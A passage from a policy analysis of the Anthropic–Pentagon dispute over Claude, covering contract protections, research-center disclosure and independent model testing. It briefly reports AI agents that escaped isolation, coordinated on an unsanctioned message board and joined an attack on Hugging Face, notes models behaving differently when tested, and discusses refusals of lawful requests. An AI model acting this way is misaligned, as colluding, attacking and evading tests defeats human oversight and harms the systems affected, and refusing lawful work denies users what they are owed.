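Anthropic's bargaining position then improved in April, when it announced Mythos, a new model it was offering to selected partners for cybersecurity work. On April 17, seven weeks after the president's ban, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Lin's injunction had suspended the ban by then, which also helped Anthropic's position.

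But a new model also needs the government's permission in ways an old contract does not. The June export-control directive, which has no known link to the dispute, applied to the products that gave Anthropic its lead. A developer thinking of refusing the Pentagon has to consider that a delayed permission is much harder to challenge than a public blacklisting. The better its unreleased model is, the more it loses from each week of delay.

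### Protections that contracts or laws could add

Some of the centers' protections would fit easily into an AI contract. A wind-down clause is the simplest, because both sides wanted a wind-down in February. It could require the developer to keep supplying the model and the Pentagon to keep paying for 180 days after either side gives notice, with the existing limits still in place. That would address the Pentagon's fear of losing a tool in the middle of an operation. It would also be easy to carry out, since the model runs on networks the developer cannot reach. The Pentagon would have to accept the limits for six more months, but it had already worked under them for two years.

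Advance notice helps most when the government has its facts wrong. A week's warning would have let Anthropic explain that it could not switch Claude off, which would have removed the main argument in Michael's memorandum. The warning would not have settled the disagreement over surveillance and weapons. Section 4713 already requires notice except in urgent cases, and the Pentagon used that exception to exclude a product it planned to keep using for up to six months. Congress could narrow the exception by requiring the secretary to state in writing what harm a ten-day wait would cause. The Pentagon could offer the same notice by contract, though the promise probably could not override a power Congress has given the secretary.

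A sponsor must review a center before deciding its future, but in Anthropic's case Hegseth announced the decision on a Friday and Michael wrote the analysis the following Monday. A better rule would require an official with no part in the negotiations to write an assessment before any announcement. The Pentagon's regulation under section 3252 came close to requiring this, but the department didn't follow it, so the rule also needs an outside enforcer. Courts can enforce it, but slowly. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition, and the 180 days for removing Claude would have run out about three weeks before the ruling. Congress could set a deadline for the ruling. It could also delay an exclusion until a court has ruled, unless the government shows evidence of tampering.

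The most valuable protection would be a ban on penalties that go beyond the contract, which the research centers lack. A statute could forbid any agency to restrict a supplier's business with other agencies or private customers because the supplier declined a contract term or enforced a limit it had disclosed before signing. The Pentagon could still cancel the contract, bar Claude from all defense work, and designate a supplier that hid a back door or answered to a foreign government. By Anthropic's estimates, such a law would have cut the cost of refusing in 2026 from billions of dollars to hundreds of millions.

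Thayer worries that a supplier might make itself indispensable and then add conditions. Requiring suppliers to disclose their limits before they sign a contract addresses this worry, because a supplier that imposed a new limit on the Pentagon partway through would get no protection.

A clause in the Pentagon's own contracts could not protect a developer as well as a statute, which would bind all the agencies and which no secretary could waive. The clause would bind only the Pentagon, but the president's order covered every agency. A developer that sued over a breach would probably get money at best, perhaps years later.

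Even a statute would not stop the government from using the Defense Production Act to demand a model without limits, and courts have not settled whether that law can force a company to supply a product different from the one it sells. Officials could also claim that they excluded a supplier for another reason. Congress could require them to prove it, as Lin did on the free speech claim, but courts tend to defer to the Pentagon on security. Anthropic could show a motive because Trump and Hegseth had announced theirs on social media. A more careful official would give no reason and leave an export license application unprocessed.

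## Disclosure, outside review and independent testing

In his risk memorandum, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic had to go to court to show that it could not. A research center and its sponsor are less likely to have such a dispute, because the center has to tell the sponsor nearly everything it does.

### What a center tells its sponsor

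The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires a center to give its sponsoring agency "full disclosure of its affairs". DoD spells this out as a duty to disclose "its activities and interactions", which would include meetings with companies as well as finished studies.

The Pentagon also reviews each center every year. The sponsor meets with the center and its main users, discusses the past year's work, and issues guidance for the next year. It grades the center on technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness. If any grade is unsatisfactory, the center must submit a plan to fix the problem.

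Every sponsoring agreement must also describe how the sponsor reviews the center's work before publication, but the instruction sets no deadline and does not limit the grounds for objecting. A sponsor could therefore negotiate a process that delays an embarrassing report for a long time. The center must deposit the results of all its Pentagon work with the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's research library, except for Top Secret documents and some on codes and communications. The deposit rule makes a report harder to suppress, since other Pentagon offices may find it even when the public cannot.

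Centers sometimes give the Pentagon unwelcome findings. One study center examined why weapons cost more than planned and concluded that the department needed to re-examine the assumptions behind its estimates. Officials told GAO that the study contributed to changes in policy, process and training. The Pentagon had presumably asked for the study, so it is stronger evidence that a center can criticize its sponsor's methods when asked than that a center would do so unasked.

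### Where oversight fell short

Disclosure helps only if someone uses it. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) reports that sponsors of the Pentagon's ten centers graded them every year, but the research and engineering office, which is in charge of the whole program, had no assured access to the grades. The office could count on seeing performance information only in the comprehensive reviews, which may be five years apart, and relied on sponsors' willingness to share in between. Officials had met resistance when they asked for other information, such as how much money went to each project.

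The Pentagon agreed to require yearly reports in the next version of its instruction and told GAO in June 2025 that it planned to issue the revision that fiscal year. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, a list that includes documents from late August 2026, still shows the 2019 version.

The Department of Homeland Security had committed more than $3 billion to its centers since 2004, and it judged two of them partly by surveying the officials who used their work. According to GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024), response rates ranged from 43% to 100%, and the office in charge had not analyzed how the missing answers might affect the results. For example, if 43 of 100 users reply and 90% of those are satisfied, the office knows of about 39 satisfied users. Depending on the views of the other 57, true satisfaction could be anywhere from 39% to 96%.

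GAO also found that five agencies within the department did not have to share their own research projects with the officials who check the centers' proposals for overlap. The department accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still lists them all as open. In January 2026 the department awarded a new contract that requires one center's operator to flag redundant projects where possible. GAO considered this insufficient, understandably, since the operator earns money from the projects it would be flagging.

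Even a perfect survey would measure only whether the customer is pleased. An official who wanted to buy a system and received a study against it may well give the center a poor mark for responsiveness or value. Outside reviewers would be less likely to penalize a center for unwelcome findings. Gallo reports that the Defense Business Board recommended that independent experts examine each center's mission and the quality of its work every seven to ten years, but that is a long interval in a field like AI.

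### What a developer could tell one government

A center makes its disclosures to its customer, the sponsoring agency. They help keep the center independent of commercial interests, because a sponsor that knows about the center's outside dealings can spot a conflict. They don't make the center more independent of the sponsor, and they can make it less so by showing the sponsor where the center is vulnerable.

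A center's sponsor already knows most of what the center discloses, because it approved the work in advance. A commercial developer has hundreds of thousands of other customers, and a duty to disclose all its "interactions" would cover them too. If a newspaper used a developer's model to search leaked Army records, for example, full disclosure would require the developer to tell the Pentagon about the newspaper.

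The table shows how the duty might apply to different kinds of information.

| Information | Who else has a claim to it | Could a developer disclose it to one government? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, and directors' outside interests | Nobody, and much of it is public at a listed company | Yes |
| Results of reliability and safety tests | Other customers who use the same model | Yes, if the other customers also learn of serious flaws |
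| Sales to defense contractors | The contractors | As a total, but not by name |
| Work for other governments | Those governments | Only with their consent |
| Customers' questions and files | The customers, under contracts and privacy law | No, unless a court or statute compels it |
| Model weights and training methods | Nobody, but they are the company's main asset | It could, but with little control over later use |

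The names of contractors that use a developer's models are more sensitive than they look. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressured Anthropic partly through the contractors that used Claude, and a full customer list would have shown officials which contractors to contact first.

Foreign customers pose the hardest problem. If an allied defense ministry runs the same model as the Pentagon, it will object if the Pentagon is told about a flaw and it is not. If the ministry suspects that the developer reports its questions to Washington, it will buy from someone else, which will make the developer more dependent on the US government. A workable rule would require the developer to disclose information about its product but not about its customers, and to give every government that buys the model roughly the same information.

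### What developers disclose now

Most of what developers give the government in advance goes to the Commerce Department. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that provide for evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

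The original agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the testing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A new administration can evidently reopen the terms of developers' disclosure.

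President Trump added a second channel in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Developers may volunteer a model for a classified test of its hacking abilities. If the director of the National Security Agency decides the model crosses a threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

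A center owes its sponsor full disclosure, whereas under the order the government is supposed to keep what it learns confidential, protect intellectual property and limit how it uses the information. But the order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which buys these models and has already punished one developer. If the NSA passed a company's test results to the officials negotiating the company's contract, the company would need some other legal basis to object, such as a contract with the NSA or a trade secrets law.

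The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it when CBS reported on it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)), so it is hard to know how much protection the government has agreed to. The Congressional Research Service warns that participating companies may face more probing questions about model design, training data and safety testing, and that the collected details could attract hackers.

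Developers also publish safety frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to add. California has required the largest developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. Anyone can read them, so they give no single customer an advantage. But each company writes its own framework, runs many of its own tests and can revise its commitments, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

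Since 2002 the Energy Department has moved toward this kind of self-reporting, relying on data that its laboratories collect about their own performance. According to Gallo, the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises on government management, urged caution in 2013. It found that the quality of the laboratories' systems varied and that the department needed to verify that they would catch problems before they occurred. The same advice would apply to anyone who relies on a developer's framework.

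The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Unlike outsiders working with a finished model, on-site evaluators can watch training and ask for tests that the company did not plan.

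Evaluators would see a lot, however, and the government that employs them is also a customer. Under the draft, they would presumably answer to a new regulator in the Commerce Department, not to the Pentagon. A developer would want the final law to bar them from sharing what they learn with purchasing offices, and to make that bar enforceable in court. Commerce itself may not be well separated from the rest of the executive branch. By early November 2026, officials at its AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which uses a newer name for the center.

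### A National AI Laboratory

A developer cannot disclose information the way a federally funded center does without harming its other customers, so it may be better to require independence of an outside reviewer instead. The Air Force did this with satellites, which companies built while the Aerospace Corporation checked their work. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, has published two proposals for doing the same with AI.

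The Federation of American Scientists' more ambitious proposal, described in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, is a new research center sponsored by the Commerce Department. The laboratory would develop ways to measure what models can do, test them for security risks, help write international standards and advise on export controls. It would not need to build frontier models. The federation estimates that building one costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while testing existing models takes millions of dollars' worth of computing a year.

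The federation describes a small and a full version. The small one would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as Commerce's only existing center, which works on cybersecurity. For the full version, the federation cites the example of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

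Congress's yearly ban on new centers applies only to the Defense Department, so it would not stop Commerce. Commerce would have to show that it has the expertise to judge the laboratory's work and that no existing source can meet its needs as effectively. It would also need steady funding from Congress. Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up, so the first models the laboratory tested would be ones that developers have not yet built.

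A single sponsor, the Commerce Department, would still control the laboratory's money. The department promotes exports, so it would have an interest in the success of every American developer, even though the laboratory itself would have no stake in any of them. The federation also wants the laboratory to help keep American companies "the trusted source for global AI solutions". If the laboratory found that a leading American model was easy to trick into helping with cyberattacks, publishing the result would hurt the exports that its sponsor wanted to increase.

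The federation suggests that CAISI help oversee the laboratory. Any White House influence over CAISI could then reach the laboratory too, though less directly, because the laboratory's staff would work for a contractor, not the government. Congress could add some protection by authorizing the laboratory in statute, as it did for the Department of Homeland Security's first centers in 2002. The law could let Commerce remove secrets from a report but bar it from blocking or changing the findings.

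### Existing centers as assessors

The second proposal is quicker because it uses centers that already exist. A policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists makes it in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the federation. The full text also appears in the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

The memo addresses a weakness in Executive Order 14409, under which the NSA helps set the threshold and its director also decides which models cross it. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, which might needlessly delay a harmless model or allow a dangerous one to be released without safeguards. Developers cannot see the classified tests, so they cannot tell whether the agency treats them and their rivals alike, which gives them less reason to volunteer.

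Under the proposal, the agencies named in the order would still write the tests. A developer would give its model to a center, which would run the tests on isolated computers and keep full records. The center would send its sponsor a classified report stating, for each standard, whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined." The NSA director would still make the final decision, but evidence from an outside body would already be on file.

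The federation names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. It argues that they have no stake in the result because developers do not fund them. The argument is sound as far as commercial independence goes.

It is much weaker on independence from the government. According to DoD's list of sponsors, the communications and computing center answers to the NSA's director of research, so it would be checking a decision made by the head of the NSA. The other three centers answer to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memorandum calling it a risk. If Anthropic submitted a model, all four possible assessors would work for either the official who makes the decision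 or the official who led the dispute. The federation concedes that the centers are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the present arrangement. That is probably right, since there is currently no outside check.

The ban on new centers would not apply, but Congress's cap on staff time would. The federation gives the cap as 6,053 staff years and estimates that the work would take 38 to 58 of them, less than 1%. But officials have long said that demand exceeds the cap, so each staff year spent on AI testing would come out of some other project. The cap does not count work that other agencies pay for, so the Treasury or Commerce, which both have roles under the order, might avoid this by funding the tests if the Pentagon sponsor agreed.

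Timing may be a bigger difficulty than the total. The estimate sets aside 20 to 30 staff years for running 15 to 30 evaluations a year, or roughly one staff year each. DoD counts a staff year as 1,810 hours. One person works about 170 hours in 30 days, so to finish within that window a center would need:

1,810 ÷ 170 ≈ 11 people working full time on one model

If three developers submitted models in the same month, the center would need 33 people, more than the whole evaluation team. It would have to rush, borrow staff from other work or make a developer wait.

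The two proposals also undercut each other a little. To justify a new laboratory, Commerce must show that existing centers cannot do the job. The federation argues this in its first proposal, describing the Software Engineering Institute's AI work as focused on defense rather than on the thorough evaluation of frontier models. The second proposal puts the same institute forward as an assessor. Both positions could be right, because testing a model's hacking skills is narrower than evaluating the model in general, but a skeptical budget official would surely quote one proposal against the other.

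### Access and pay

Every tester needs the model, and under the order a developer may decline to provide it. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers as a possible gap. Centers usually get other companies' data through the government, which can share what it already has, but the government does not have unreleased models.

In 2017 the Pentagon began a pilot program to spare its centers from asking hundreds of contractors for permission to use their data. MeriTalk reported that six of the ten centers took part, with 33 projects. The Pentagon had no plan for evaluating the pilot, which was due to end in December 2020, and GAO warned that this would leave Congress with little information for deciding what should follow. Frontier AI has fewer suppliers, so a center could easily ask all of them for permission, but a single refusal would matter much more.

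If a center sends its questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read them and train the next model to answer them. Running the tests on the center's own computers prevents this, but the developer has to hand over a copy of its weights. The copy also has to match what customers will use, including the filters, because a model that refuses dangerous requests in the test may behave differently once its filters are loosened for a customer.

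A purchasing rule could make testing less dependent on developers' goodwill. The Pentagon could require developers to give an approved tester the same version of the model they sell to it, before delivery and after every major update. This would put little burden on developers and would be easy to enforce, because the Pentagon could refuse delivery. The rule would not cover models that the Pentagon does not buy.

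Good testers are also expensive. According to the federation, a new PhD at an AI company often earns twice the maximum salary of most federal employees, and senior researchers earn five times the maximum or more. The maximum is roughly $200,000, so a senior researcher can cost $1 million a year. Thirty of them would use up the small laboratory's entire budget. The Software Engineering Institute's budget is about $186,000 per employee, which must cover buildings and computers as well as salaries.

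Centers are free of federal pay limits, but they can hardly match those offers. The federation expects to attract people in other ways, such as by letting them choose important problems and publish the results, and notes that many top researchers in industry have been looking for university jobs at much lower salaries. Some would surely come, but the freedom to publish would have to be real, because a sponsor's right to review every paper could deter the people the laboratory needs. Staff who come for a few years may hope to return to a developer, so the centers' conflict screening would have to cover job offers as well as shares.

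### Private testers

Private organizations already test frontier models, and some take fees from the companies they assess. A tester that earns $10 million a year, $2 million of it from one developer, would lose a fifth of its income if that developer left, so it would have some reason to phrase a bad result gently. A tester that takes no fees still needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records.

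That dependence does not always produce soft findings. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated their behavior. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. But the incident was already public, and companies find it harder to refuse access after a scandal.

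The federation's memo cites FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, as a model. Accredited assessors examine a cloud company's security, and a federal official then decides whether to accept the risk. The memo adopts this division of roles but not the payment arrangement, in which the cloud company normally chooses and pays its assessor.

| Tester | Who pays | Who controls access to the model | Whom it would be costly to displease |
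|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's AI center | Congress, through Commerce | The developer, by voluntary agreement | The administration |
| Proposed National AI Laboratory | Mainly Commerce | The developer, unless a law or contract requires access | Commerce |
| Existing defense centers | The Pentagon | The developer, under a voluntary framework | The Pentagon |
| Private tester with fees | Developers | The developer | Developers |
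| Private tester without fees | Donors | The developer | Donors, and developers that grant access |

Every tester in the table faces pressure from someone, but a defense center has little to fear from a developer, and a private tester has little to fear from the Pentagon. If both test the same model and agree, pressure from the developer or the Pentagon is unlikely to explain the result. Testing twice would cost more, and GAO tends to treat overlapping research as waste, but some duplication would be useful here.

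### What a test can settle

Testing is a good way to check factual claims about a model. Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare partly because it believed Claude could not do it reliably. An outside tester could check that belief by giving Claude thousands of simulated radar tracks and counting how often it mistakes an airliner for a missile.

The numbers needed are large. If a model makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, because a model with that error rate would pass all 1,000 trials about one time in 20:

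(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

A system that classifies 100,000 objects a year could then make up to 300 mistakes. To show that the error rate is below one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 error-free trials under conditions that resemble real combat. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Inspection alone can settle some claims. A center with access to the Pentagon's classified network could probably have established within days whether Anthropic could switch off or alter a deployed model. Independent testing in such cases gives a developer some protection from its customer, because officials find it harder to act on a mistake.

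Testing cannot settle whether the developer may refuse a use. If the tests had shown that Claude identified missiles better than any sailor, Anthropic would have lost its technical reason for one ban, and the Pentagon would have had a stronger case for demanding the model. Anthropic's other ban, on mass surveillance of Americans, never depended on reliability, since a model that profiles people is more worrying when it does so accurately.

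Test results can be used against a developer. A thorough evaluation would record how often the model refuses lawful requests, and the D.C. Circuit relied on such refusals when it upheld the exclusion of Claude. An accurate report that the model refused 4% of lawful military requests, for example, would be useful to the Army, but it would also give the Pentagon better evidence for a designation than it had in March.
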